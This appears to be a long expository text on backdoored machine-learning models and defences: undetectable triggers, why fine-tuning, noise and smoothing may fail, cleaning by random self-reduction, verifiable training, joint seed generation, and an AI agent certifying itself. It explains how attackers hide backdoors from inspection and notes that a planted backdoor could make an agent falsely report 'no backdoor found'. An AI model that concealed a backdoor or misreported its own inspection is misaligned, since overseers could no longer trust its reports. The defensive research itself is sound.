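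Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, showed that for every learnable classification task, either the defender or the attacker can succeed if given sufficiently more resources than the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, either a defender with a trillion units of computation can withstand every attacker with fewer than a million, or an attacker with a trillion can fool every defender with fewer than a million. The guarantees are weak, however. In one setting, the defence either keeps errors on the attacker's inputs below 25% or flags those inputs at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points, and a difference that small would not help in deciding about one loan application.

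The Alignment Research Center has proposed versions of its game that come closer to modeling a real adversary. In one, the attacker chooses the trigger, but it must satisfy a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The RSA example would not qualify, because anyone can check the factors quickly by multiplying them. In another, the original function must come from training on a dataset, so the attacker can no longer design it to make the backdoor easy to hide. A third lets the defender see every step of the attacker's computation.

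## Cleaning a model without finding its backdoor

The bank needs reliable loan decisions more than it needs to know whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. It could process every delivered model in a way that would remove a backdoor if there were one. Two obvious methods are further training and averaging the model's outputs over nearby inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how an attacker who expects them can get around both. A method from 2024 works against any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model, even if an attacker chooses the trigger, but only for tasks with a special mathematical structure.

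### Further training

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly calculates how the training error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A weight stays where it is if small changes to it don't affect the error. The bank might hope that a few rounds of gradient descent on clean data would disrupt a backdoor with much less computation than training a new network.

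Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs their majority answer. The new network computes the same function, with about three times as many weights and one extra layer. Changing a single weight in a copy can alter only that copy's output, so the majority stays the same. The majority unit adds the three outputs and compares the sum with 1.5, and changing its threshold or any one of its weights by less than 1.5 doesn't affect the result. Every derivative is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights and the backdoor unchanged.

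This trick would be easy to spot in practice. A bank would notice if training never changed any weights, and it could then delete two of the copies and train the third. The proof also uses units that output either 0 or 1, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere even without the trick. Practitioners train networks with other kinds of unit for this reason. The proof also covers only training errors that depend on the network's answers, but many training programs also shrink all the weights a little at every step, regardless of the answers. If the threshold stayed at 1.5, the majority unit would stop working once its three weights fell below 0.5.

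The signature backdoor survives training less conspicuously. Its check rejects every input without a valid signature, so if the check ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, it outputs zero on all the bank's training data and gradient descent does not change its weights. The classifier beside it learns normally. To change the check's weights, the bank would need a training example with a valid signature, which it cannot produce. Results vary for other backdoors, and fine-tuning removed some of the image backdoors tested in 2026 but left others intact.

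### Noise, pruning and starting again

The 2022 paper doesn't analyse cruder treatments, but its constructions suggest what they would do.

The persistence proof covers changes to one weight at a time, whereas random noise on all the weights affects all three copies at once. If the noise makes each copy wrong on a share *p* of inputs, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on a share 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 0.03% for *p* = 1% and 2.8% for *p* = 10%. The three copies therefore protect both the classifier and the backdoor against mild noise. A signature check may be more fragile than the classifier because all its conditions must hold at once. With 500 conditions that each fail 1% of the time, a valid signature would pass only 0.7% of the time. Snoogle could prevent this by giving the check very large weights.

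Noise should work much better against the random-feature backdoor, whose key has to shift every unit by half a turn. Noise with standard deviation σ on each weight changes that shift by about σ times the length of the key. A key that covers 500 positions has a length of about 45, so noise of 0.01 adds a random error of about 0.45 of a turn. The shifted cosines are then practically unrelated to the original ones, and the key works no better than chance. An ordinary input of length 1 picks up an error of only 0.01 of a turn, which would barely affect the classifier's output. A ten-position key, with a length of 6.3, would still work despite this noise, but the lattice problem that hides it is easy to solve.

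Pruning removes units that contribute little on ordinary data. The units that perform a signature check contribute nothing there, so they should be among the first removed, unless Snoogle also uses them for classification. In a random-feature network, however, every unit carries the backdoor, so if the bank deletes half of them, the key still reverses the outputs of the rest.

Retraining from scratch removes any backdoor if the bank uses its own random numbers and data it trusts, but the bank hired Snoogle to avoid that expense. The bank could save on labelled data by training a new network to imitate the delivered model's answers. This works against the signature backdoor because the delivered model agrees with the original classifier on every input the bank can feasibly find. The new network therefore comes out as it would have if Snoogle had never added the signature check. But the bank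 still pays for the computation, and the new network may copy faults in the original classifier.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Adding noise to the input instead of the weights gives *randomised smoothing*, the technique behind one of the robustness certificates described earlier. In the version of Goldwasser and colleagues, the model *h* outputs a score between −1 and 1. The bank replaces *h*(*x*) with *h̃*(*x*), the average of *h*(*x* + *t*) over random Gaussian changes *t* whose entries have standard deviation σ. The theorem has two parts:

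- |*h̃*(*x*) − *h̃*(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2/σ) · ‖*x* − *y*‖;
- error of *h̃* ≤ error of *h* + 2*L*σ√*d*.

The error is the average distance from the true score, *d* is the number of entries in the input, and *L* is an upper bound on how fast the true score changes with the input. The first part holds for any *h*, even one built maliciously, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from almost the same distribution. The second part assumes that the true score changes gradually and that inputs are spread evenly over some region, but the bank can instead measure the accuracy of *h̃* on test data. The bank can estimate the average over noisy copies to within 0.1 with 99% confidence by running the model about 1,060 times, regardless of how many entries the input has.

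More noise gives more protection but less accuracy. To guarantee that a change of length 1 moves the score by at most 0.25, σ must be about 15. A 512-bit signature changes up to 513 bits of the input, a distance of about 23, so the same guarantee would require a σ of about 350. On inputs made of zeros and ones, that much noise would hide all the information the classifier needs.

The guarantee therefore requires the backdoor's change to be much smaller than the noise, and an attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses a larger change. Even much less noise would break a plain signature, since a single wrong bit makes it invalid. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that Snoogle can add an error-correcting code, which makes the signature recoverable from a damaged copy.

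*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes an attack that smoothing cannot stop. A tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the supplier has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The people on the list don't have to alter their returns. Snoogle could similarly make its model approve every application that resembles a particular customer's. The model would then approve all the noisy copies of that customer's application, so their average would also be "approve". So few applications resemble that customer's that the model's accuracy would hardly change. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem, which guarantees similar scores for similar applications and a low average error, but doesn't guarantee that any particular score is right.

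### Asking about random inputs instead

An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs near one input, but corrupting them on a large share of all inputs would ruin the model's accuracy. For some tasks, the bank can therefore compute the right output for a suspect input from the model's outputs on random inputs. Computer scientists call such tasks *randomly self-reducible* and have used this property since the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

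A simple case is a function *f* that adds up the bits in certain secret positions and outputs 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. For any two inputs *x* and *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) + *f*(*r*),

where + adds bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose *f* uses the first and third bits, and the bank wants the answer for *x* = 1011. It picks *r* = 0110 at random, which makes *x* + *r* = 1101. The model answers 1 for both 1101 and 0110. Their sum is 0, which is the right answer for 1011.

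Suppose Snoogle has corrupted 1% of the model's answers, including the one for *x*. Because *r* is random, *x* + *r* is just as random, whatever *x* is. Each of the two questions has a 1% chance of getting a corrupted answer, so the attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The bank repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes the majority answer. With 15 attempts, or 30 questions, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than two in ten billion.

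The method works even if Snoogle chooses *x* with full knowledge of the model and the method, because Snoogle doesn't choose *r*. The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues lacked this protection against a chosen trigger. The only requirement on the model is accuracy. If the model is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, an attempt can fail half the time, and voting across attempts no longer helps.

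### What counts as a clean result

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* defines a backdoor broadly, as any procedure an attacker uses to pick one of the many functions that are accurate enough to pass the bank's test. The definition covers secret lists as well as triggers.

A *mitigator* is an efficient algorithm that can query the delivered model *f̃* and draw fresh labelled examples of the task. It is *secure* if, for each task in an agreed family, there is a fixed distribution of clean models with the following property. Whenever the error of *f̃* is at most ε₀,

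- the mitigator's output follows almost the same distribution as the clean models;
- its error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

The clean distribution depends on the task but not on *f̃*. An honest model and a backdoored one therefore lead to essentially the same result if both are accurate enough. The result can still contain the mistakes of a clean model, but not ones that Snoogle selected.

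"Almost the same" can mean that the total variation distance is negligible. For models that output numbers, the paper also uses a weaker standard, under which each answer must be within δ of the clean model's answer, except with negligible probability.

The bank can check the accuracy of *f̃* with a test set. It has to assume that the task belongs to the agreed family, but Snoogle can't influence this, because the true labels don't depend on the model.

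A bank could satisfy the definition by discarding *f̃* and training its own model, so a mitigator is useful only if it needs far fewer resources than that. A *global* mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a *local* one produces a clean answer for a single input, which can take far fewer resources.

### Rules built from a few strong parities

The global method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* applies to inputs that consist of *n* random values, each +1 or −1. A *parity* is the product of the values in some set of positions. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its *Fourier coefficients*. For example, the majority of three values is

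½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

A function is *τ-heavy* if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so this one is ½-heavy. The mitigator works in three steps:

1. Query the delivered model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the parities with large coefficients without trying all 2ⁿ sets of positions.
2. Estimate the coefficient of each parity on this list from fresh labelled examples.
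3. Output the weighted sum, or its sign if the task calls for a yes-or-no answer.

The delivered model affects only the list. If its error is small enough compared with τ², each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the heavy function's corresponding coefficient. Parities that belong on the list then have coefficients of at least 2τ/3, and the others have coefficients of at most τ/3. Every model this accurate therefore produces the same list, whether or not someone tampered with it. If the allowed error were as large as τ², Snoogle could delete a parity from the model, and the queries would not recover it.

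For yes-or-no tasks, the theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)². This is very strict even for decision trees with only a few questions.

| Questions the tree asks | Smallest possible coefficient | Highest error rate the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 in 2,304 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 in 36,864 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 1 in 38 million |

The limit includes errors that no model could avoid because the true labels are partly random. Nobody can predict loan repayments accurately enough to meet it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the bank's task.

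Where the theorem applies, it can greatly reduce the computation needed. For trees of up to log₂ *n* questions, the standard method of learning from random examples takes on the order of *n*^(log *n*) steps, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 1,024. Researchers conjecture that no method can learn from random examples in polynomial time, even when the function depends on only log₂ *n* of the input variables. The mitigator takes polynomial time because it can choose which examples to query.

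### Linear and polynomial rules

The local methods apply when the true function is close to a linear function or a polynomial over the real numbers, and inputs are spread evenly over a bounded, convex region. The method for bits doesn't carry over directly, because if the bank subtracts a random point from the suspect input *x*, the result may lie outside the region, where nothing is known about the model's accuracy.

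The mitigator instead picks two random points on a straight line with *x*, each equally likely to fall anywhere in the region, so the model is probably right about both. It fits a line through the model's two answers and reads off the value at *x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median, which removes the occasional value that is far off.

This method can greatly magnify the model's errors when the region has many dimensions, because nearly all the volume then lies close to the edge. If *x* is at the centre of a ball with 100 dimensions, both points typically lie about 99% of the way out and only about 1% of the radius apart. If they are at distances of 0.99 and 1.00, and the model's answers there are off by 1 in opposite directions, the line through them misses the value at *x* by about 199.

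The theorem guarantees a cleaned answer to within δ only if the model is right to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. If the bank's model sets credit limits from ten numbers and is normally right to within $1, the cleaned limit is guaranteed only to within $200. With 1,000 numbers, the margin is $20,000. Snoogle can still decide where the answer falls within that margin.

Rounding can remove most of that control. The mitigator adds a random offset to the cleaned answer and rounds down to a multiple of some step. With a margin of $200 and a step of $4,000, Snoogle can affect the rounded answer at most 5% of the time, but the answer may be off by as much as $4,200.

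A second method assumes that the noise in the true labels is independent and harmless. Snoogle can then bias the first method's answers only by adding a constant, which the mitigator estimates by comparing the model's answers with fresh labelled examples. Once the mitigator subtracts this constant, the expected answer for every input is exactly right, although Snoogle may still affect how much the answers vary. The error grows by a factor of about *n*^0.9 instead of *n*. For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, this only halves the error.

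For a polynomial of degree *d*, the mitigator samples *d* + 1 points on a line through *x* and fits a curve through the model's outputs at those points.

| The truth is close to | What the mitigator produces | Fresh labelled examples | Learning afresh | Growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision tree with log₂ *n* questions | Whole model | Polynomial in *n* | About *n*^(log *n*) steps | Constant factor |
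| A linear function | One answer | None | About *n* examples | 20*n* |
| A linear function, harmless noise | One answer | Some | About *n* examples | About *n*^0.9 |
| A polynomial of degree *d* | One answer | None | About *n*^*d* examples | About (*nd*²)^*d* |

The number of queries to the delivered model doesn't depend on *n* for the basic linear method or the polynomial one. But linear rules are also easy to learn from scratch. With little noise, learning one with 1,000 inputs takes somewhat more than 1,000 examples and a moment on a laptop. As the degree grows, cleaning saves more over learning from scratch, but it also multiplies the error more. A quadratic rule with 100 inputs has 5,151 coefficients to learn, while cleaning could multiply the model's errors by about 160,000, again ignoring constants.

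### When cleaning costs as much as relearning

No black-box mitigator can beat relearning for every distribution of inputs. If the bank had one that did, it could do without Snoogle's model, by an argument that Vitaly Feldman published in 2009. The bank would collect a random sample of labelled examples, treat it as the entire set of possible inputs, and answer the mitigator's queries from it. The mitigator would receive the same answers as from a perfectly honest model on that small set of inputs. The bank could therefore learn from examples alone, in about the same time as the mitigator takes. The required sample is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, the measure of variety from the previous section.

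This argument fails if the mitigator works only for a particular distribution, because a small sample looks nothing like, say, all strings of random bits. This can matter a lot for the function that adds up secret bits, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to learn from noisy examples (a hardness assumption called *learning parity with noise*). But with a model that is right 99% of the time, the bank needs only 30 queries for a reliable answer.

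However, random bits alone are not enough. If the true answers are independent coin tosses, the model's answer to one question gives no information about the answer to any other. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that any mitigator for such functions can be replaced with a learner that does just as well using only random examples. On average, the learner needs about twice as many examples as the mitigator's examples and queries combined.

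Both results concern black-box access. An inspector who can read the weights might do better, but the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues show that reading the weights can fail too.

For some tasks, a trainer can plant a backdoor, called a watermark, that nobody with limited computing power can remove. The trainer keeps a set of secret inputs that look ordinary. Anyone who receives the model and has limited computing power will make unusually many errors on these inputs, so their attempts to clean the model must fail there. Someone with enough resources to train an independent model will not make so many errors. Gluch et al. proved that a classification task allows such a watermark if it has neither a defence nor an attack of the kinds described in the previous section. They also constructed a watermark for some tasks of bounded VC dimension, so keeping the classification rule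 simple doesn't guarantee that a model can be cleaned with limited computing power.

### Is it easier to correct an answer than to flag an input?

For the function that adds up secret bits, the bank can also flag triggers as they arrive by checking where the model's answer differs from the cleaned one, because the model is almost certainly wrong on those inputs.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied how far this connection holds. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends inputs, and a defender responds. Under *defence by detection*, the defender must flag the inputs if the model gets too many of them wrong. Under *defence by mitigation*, the defender may also supply better answers, and fails only if it gives too many wrong answers without flagging the inputs.

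A classification task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A defender who can detect bad inputs can mitigate by flagging them and passing on the model's answers to the rest. Conversely, a defender who can mitigate can detect by comparing their own answers with the model's and flagging the inputs if too many answers differ.

The second argument fails when a question has many good answers. Two good summaries of the same report will almost always differ, so a difference doesn't show that either is bad. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

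Every input in this task has a difficulty level *k*, and a correct answer is itself an input of level *k* + √*k* or higher. A model trained on *K* examples can handle levels up to about *K*. The attacker gives the model an easy input, then feeds each answer back in until the model fails. With *K* = 1,000,000, this takes about 2,000 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the input that the model failed on. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, so the defender cannot tell that this one is unusual. But a defender who draws on the order of √*K* fresh examples, around a thousand here, can build a slightly stronger model that answers correctly. The attacker cannot reach much higher levels because they cannot extract harder inputs from the published model.

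The task is artificial, and its trainer is honest. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer may be the attacker. Still, the construction shows that a defender can sometimes answer dangerous inputs well without being able to recognise them.

### Do language tasks have the right structure?

Some tasks people give language models are randomly self-reducible, such as multiplication when only the last few digits matter. To find the last two digits of 7 × 8, the bank replaces 7 with 52 + 55 and 8 with 91 + 17, choosing the numbers at random so that the sums end in 07 and 08. It asks the model for 52 × 91, 52 × 17, 55 × 91 and 55 × 17. The answers end in 32, 84, 05 and 35, which add up to 156, so the result is 56. Each question is a random pair of numbers, unrelated to 7 and 8. If the model is wrong on 1% of pairs, an attempt fails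 at most 4% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated attempts reduces this further.

It is much harder to see how answers to random legal questions could be combined into the answer to a particular one. The random questions would also have to look like ordinary prompts, because the model's measured accuracy doesn't cover strings of random words. Rewording the suspect prompt in many ways is easy, but this amounts to smoothing. All the versions share the same meaning, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting every prompt about a certain company or person. Voting is also hard when the answers are long texts, because two good ones rarely match.

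A classifier of film reviews comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because a roughly linear rule, a weighted count of positive and negative words, often predicts the verdict fairly well. But the theorem requires words to occur evenly and independently, and they don't. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the factor of 20*n* is also 600,000, so the original score would have to be accurate to about one part in a million for the cleaned one to be useful.

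*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* presents its theorems as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day clean real models. Using them on language models would first require a way to break a prompt into unrelated prompts whose answers determine the original answer.

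## Verifying the training and its random numbers

A bank that can neither inspect nor reliably clean Snoogle's model can still check how Snoogle made it. Under *verifiable delegation*, Snoogle trains the model and proves that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The bank checks the proof with far less computation than the training took. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this in 2022 as a defence against their own backdoors, but pointed out that it fails if Snoogle picks the random numbers.

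### How a trainer can prove what it computed

An honest trainer must always be able to convince the bank, and a dishonest one must almost always fail. Most current systems use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which also keep the weights and data secret from whoever checks the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three building blocks:

- **Commitments.** Snoogle publishes a short fingerprint of the data and weights. It can't change them afterwards, but it can reveal single entries and show that they match the fingerprint.
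- **Sumcheck.** Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which are long sums. The sumcheck protocol verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds. In each round the bank sends a random challenge, and Snoogle's reply halves the remaining problem. A billion terms take about 30 rounds.
- **Lookups.** Functions such as exponentials are awkward to check as arithmetic, so Snoogle proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table fixed in advance.

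These proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas ordinary training rounds decimals at every operation. Existing systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the computation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient proofs in which both prover and verifier may round. But every check must then tolerate a small error, which a dishonest prover can exploit each time. The bank can avoid this problem by specifying whole-number training and accepting the model that results.

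### Why the random numbers need their own check

Snoogle could plant the random-feature backdoor and still pass such a proof, because it only has to tamper with the random starting weights. If Snoogle supplies those weights as an input to the proof, every later step is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies.

The bank can supply the random numbers itself. This protects the bank, but it also lets the bank plant a backdoor, which matters if a regulator or the bank's customers rely on the model too.

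Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers properly. A list of numbers doesn't show how it was chosen, but Snoogle could prove that a public generator produced the list from a short *seed*. A 256-bit seed has only about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the weights of an honest network with 1,200 units have about a 1 in 10⁸³⁹ chance of fitting a given backdoor key. Even if Snoogle would accept any of 10⁶⁰ keys, almost certainly no seed produces a backdoored network. But Snoogle could still train with many seeds and keep the model it likes best. If one honest model in a thousand wrongly approves a friend's application, Snoogle should get such a model in about a thousand training runs.

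The remaining remedy is for several parties to generate the seed together, so that no single party controls it. The seed is random as long as at least one of them is honest.

### A coin flip between the bank and Snoogle

Goldwasser and colleagues point to a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981. A version for training could work like this:

1. The bank and Snoogle fix the training program, the data and a public generator.
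2. Snoogle picks a random 256-bit string *a* and some random padding *r*, and sends the bank *c* = *H*(*a*, *r*), where *H* is a cryptographic hash function. This is its commitment. The bank can't work out *a* from *c*, and Snoogle can't find a different string that fits *c*.
3. The bank picks a random 256-bit string *b* and sends it to Snoogle.
4. Snoogle opens the commitment by sending *a* and *r*, and the bank checks that they give *c*.
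5. Both compute the seed *a* ⊕ *b*, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. The generator expands it into all the random numbers that the training needs.

With four-bit strings, *a* = 1011 and *b* = 0110 give the seed 1101. If one string is random and the other doesn't depend on it, the seed is random. The commitment ensures this independence. If Snoogle sent *a* in the open, the bank could choose *b* to produce any seed it wanted.

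Snoogle can still spoil the protocol by refusing to open. It learns the seed after step 3, before the bank does, and could blame a computer failure if it dislikes the result. If the bank agrees to start again, Snoogle gets a second draw. For a single bit, one refusal raises the chance of the value it wants from 1/2 to 3/4. Using *b* alone as the seed after a refusal would be worse. Snoogle could commit to *a* = 1, wait for *b*, and then always get the bit it wants by either opening or refusing. Choosing among a few full-length seeds would not help Snoogle plant a key, but it could help it choose among honest models. A short deadline for opening would mostly prevent this, because Snoogle would have to train a model to find out what a seed produces.

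The bank can do less damage than Snoogle. If it sends a string that isn't random, the seed is still random as long as *a* is. It could falsely claim that the opening failed, but anyone with a record of the messages can check that claim. Outsiders have no protection if the bank and Snoogle collude. A regulator could join as a third party, but each added party might also refuse to open its commitment.

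Step 1 has to come first because otherwise Snoogle could learn the seed and then adapt the data to the starting weights.

### What proofs and repeated runs cost

There are several ways to check the training itself. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves every step of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), software on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and recomputes a random few.

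| Method | Parameters | Cost to the trainer | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof of each fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | About 1,000 times the plain step | The original model |
| Exact repetition of any step | 1.61 billion | Training about 5 times slower | The shared software library |
| Fingerprints and random repetition | 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times the time, 1.11 times the memory | The starting weights and a scrambled program on the trainer's machine |

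Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). A thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours. At the same ratio of proving time to training time, proving a month-long training run would take about 80 years on the same hardware. Proofs are slow partly because they use numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16, and partly because they must account for every intermediate value. One step on a model with seven billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although not all at once. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

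In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving the full training of a language model takes too much computation to be practical. They cite a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, a much smaller image network. Their own system proves only how well the finished model scores. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the trainer proves the score. For the operations they measured, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. It is so much faster because it doesn't check the training. Like the bank's test set, it can't reveal an undetectable backdoor.

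### Getting the same bits twice

Repeating a training run is a useful check only if an honest repetition gives the same result, and it usually doesn't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware.

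*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across GPU types or software versions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers recreated the training of published language models from their original seeds. The starting weights matched exactly, but runs with the same seed then diverged.

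One response is to accept small differences. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer recomputes selected blocks of the fine-tuning and accepts results within a rounding tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes inside such a tolerance. Small changes could add up over a long training run. For example, OPEN-1B was trained for 80,957 steps. If a checker allowed each weight to be off by a millionth at every step, the total error in a weight could in principle reach 0.08, four times the typical size of that model's starting weights.

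Exact repetition closes this gap. *Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on ordinary processors, as long as the checker knows which GPU the trainer used. Donaghy and colleagues instead changed the training software. Their library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. *Verde* (2025) uses the same library to settle disputes between providers that have run the same job. A referee recomputes the part they disagree on, so one honest provider is enough to get the correct result.

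Repeating all of OPEN-1B's training on one machine is infeasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps. If a trainer had tampered with 300 steps, checking a random 1% of all steps would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the same check would miss an edit to the weights in a single step 99% of the time, so the volunteers together need to check every step.

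A complete audit would still not show that the random numbers were fair. OPEN-1B's trainers chose the seed themselves, and although 42 is so popular with programmers that it is unlikely to be the result of a search, a bank shouldn't have to rely on that. Liu and Sharma assume that the checker already has the correct starting weights, which is where the random-feature backdoor would be hidden. A jointly generated seed would fix this problem in both systems.

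### What a verified run leaves open

A proof that Snoogle used certain data doesn't show that the data was clean. If Snoogle supplied poisoned examples, training correctly on them would still install the backdoor. Verification does establish which data Snoogle used, so the bank can search it later, and it rules out backdoors that require tampering with the random numbers or the weights.

The agreed algorithm may itself contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an attack that hides an extra branch in the network's structure. After researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, the trigger still worked 96.2% of the time. An ordinary poisoning backdoor worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. In a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added branch.

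A compromised compiler can add such a branch when it translates a finished model into the program that the bank runs. The backdoor then appears in neither the training code nor the weights. Software developers guard against bad compilers with *reproducible builds*, in which several people compile the same source code independently and compare the results bit for bit. Tampering on one machine then shows up as a difference, but the check fails if everyone uses the same compromised tool. Every audit of OPEN-1B relies on the RepOps library, which its makers call proprietary, so a change planted in it could affect the original run and every repetition in the same way.

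Compromised hardware poses a similar risk when auditors repeat a run on the same kind of chip. A cryptographic proof of training is less vulnerable, because a fault in Snoogle's chips or compiler would produce an invalid proof. But the proof doesn't cover the machine on which the bank later uses the model. The bank could also demand a proof with every answer, though generating one takes close to 15 minutes for a long prompt to a model with 13 billion parameters.

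Goldwasser and colleagues consider another limit more serious than the cost. Verifiable delegation works when the bank buys only computing power and can specify the algorithm. If the bank is paying for Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle chooses the network's structure, the data and the settings, and the proof shows only that Snoogle followed its own plan. The same problem arises when Snoogle fine-tunes an existing model. The zkLoRA proof covers the add-on matrices, but any backdoor already in the original weights remains.

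### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues also turn their deep-network backdoor into a proof of who trained a model. To claim the model, the trainer reveals the backdoor key *z*, a pattern of plus and minus ones that the first layer maps to nearly zero and that nobody else can feasibly find. Anyone can then run the model on *z* and on an all-zero input and check that the outputs are nearly identical.

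If the trainer reveals *z*, anyone else can use it to claim the model and activate the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof that the trainer knows a suitable pattern, which the trainer could repeat without revealing the pattern. They expect the proof to be fairly efficient because the check involves running the model only twice.

However, if the bank and Snoogle jointly generate the random numbers for the first layer, Snoogle can't plant a pattern there to prove ownership later. A customer who accepts this mark of ownership also accepts that the trainer holds a working backdoor key.

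The check also can't rule out changes made to the model after training. It depends almost entirely on the first layer, which gives nearly the same output for both inputs. If someone retrained all the later layers, or planted another backdoor in them, the final outputs would still nearly match unless the new layers greatly magnified small differences.

A rival could even replace the mark. In the fraud monitor with 1,000 inputs, the rival could make the first layer cancel the rival's own pattern by changing each of the layer's weights by about 0.03, and would then pass the check on the altered model. Snoogle's pattern, which used to shift each first-layer value by less than 0.001, would now typically shift it by about 1, so Snoogle could fail the check on a model it had trained. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only attempts to claim the model as Snoogle delivered it.

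## What an AI can certify after a rival has had access to it

Training proofs and joint coin flips help only if someone arranged them before training began. Suppose the bank now uses an AI agent, a language model that reads applications, looks things up and makes decisions on its own. The bank discovers that a rival lender has had access to the agent, and asks it to certify that it is still sound.

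The theorems are stated in terms of clients and service providers, so applying them to this agent takes some inference. They still apply when the inspector is an AI, because the definition of undetectability covers every efficient algorithm. Treating the agent as a classifier is less certain, because most of the theorems are about models that sort inputs into classes, whereas an agent writes long texts, uses software tools and keeps notes.

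The theorems also assume that the inspector is separate from the model. An agent that inspects itself may rely on the part that the rival altered. For example, the rival could plant a backdoor that makes the agent answer "no backdoor found" whenever it is asked for an inspection. The checks should therefore run outside the agent, on a machine the rival couldn't reach.

What the agent can certify depends mainly on what the rival controlled.

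| What the rival controlled | Theorem that applies | Most useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, trusted copy exists | None | Compare hashes, restore the copy |
| Finished weights, no copy | Signature theorem if the inspector sees only answers; otherwise it depends on the model | Clean the outputs or retrain |
| Training data only | Kaneko's limit on poisoning | Recover the rule, or retrain without the data |
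| Random numbers used in training | White-box theorems for networks with random layers | Retrain with jointly generated numbers |
| The whole training | Signature theorem; white-box theorems for some models | Retrain elsewhere |

The agent can certify that nobody has tampered with its weights since a given date only with a trusted copy of them. In the other four cases, it can at most make the weakest of the three claims, that its outputs are as good as a clean model's, and only for the few tasks where cleaning works. It cannot certify in any of the five cases that no backdoor exists.

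### Altered weights and a trusted copy

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long. If the bank stored a fingerprint of the agent's weights where the rival couldn't change it, the bank can compare it with the current file's fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody has published a feasible way to alter a file while keeping its fingerprint under a modern hash function. If the bank has a full copy of the weights, it can compare the files byte by byte, which requires no hardness assumption. At two gigabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes for a two-terabyte model.

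This is compatible with the theorems, which limit an inspector who receives one model and must decide whether honest or malicious training produced it. Honest training gives different weights each time, so that inspector has no single correct file to compare the model with. An inspector with a copy of the original only has to check whether two files are equal. A test that flags every file that differs from the copy catches every alteration, however well disguised, and never flags the original, so its advantage is 100%.

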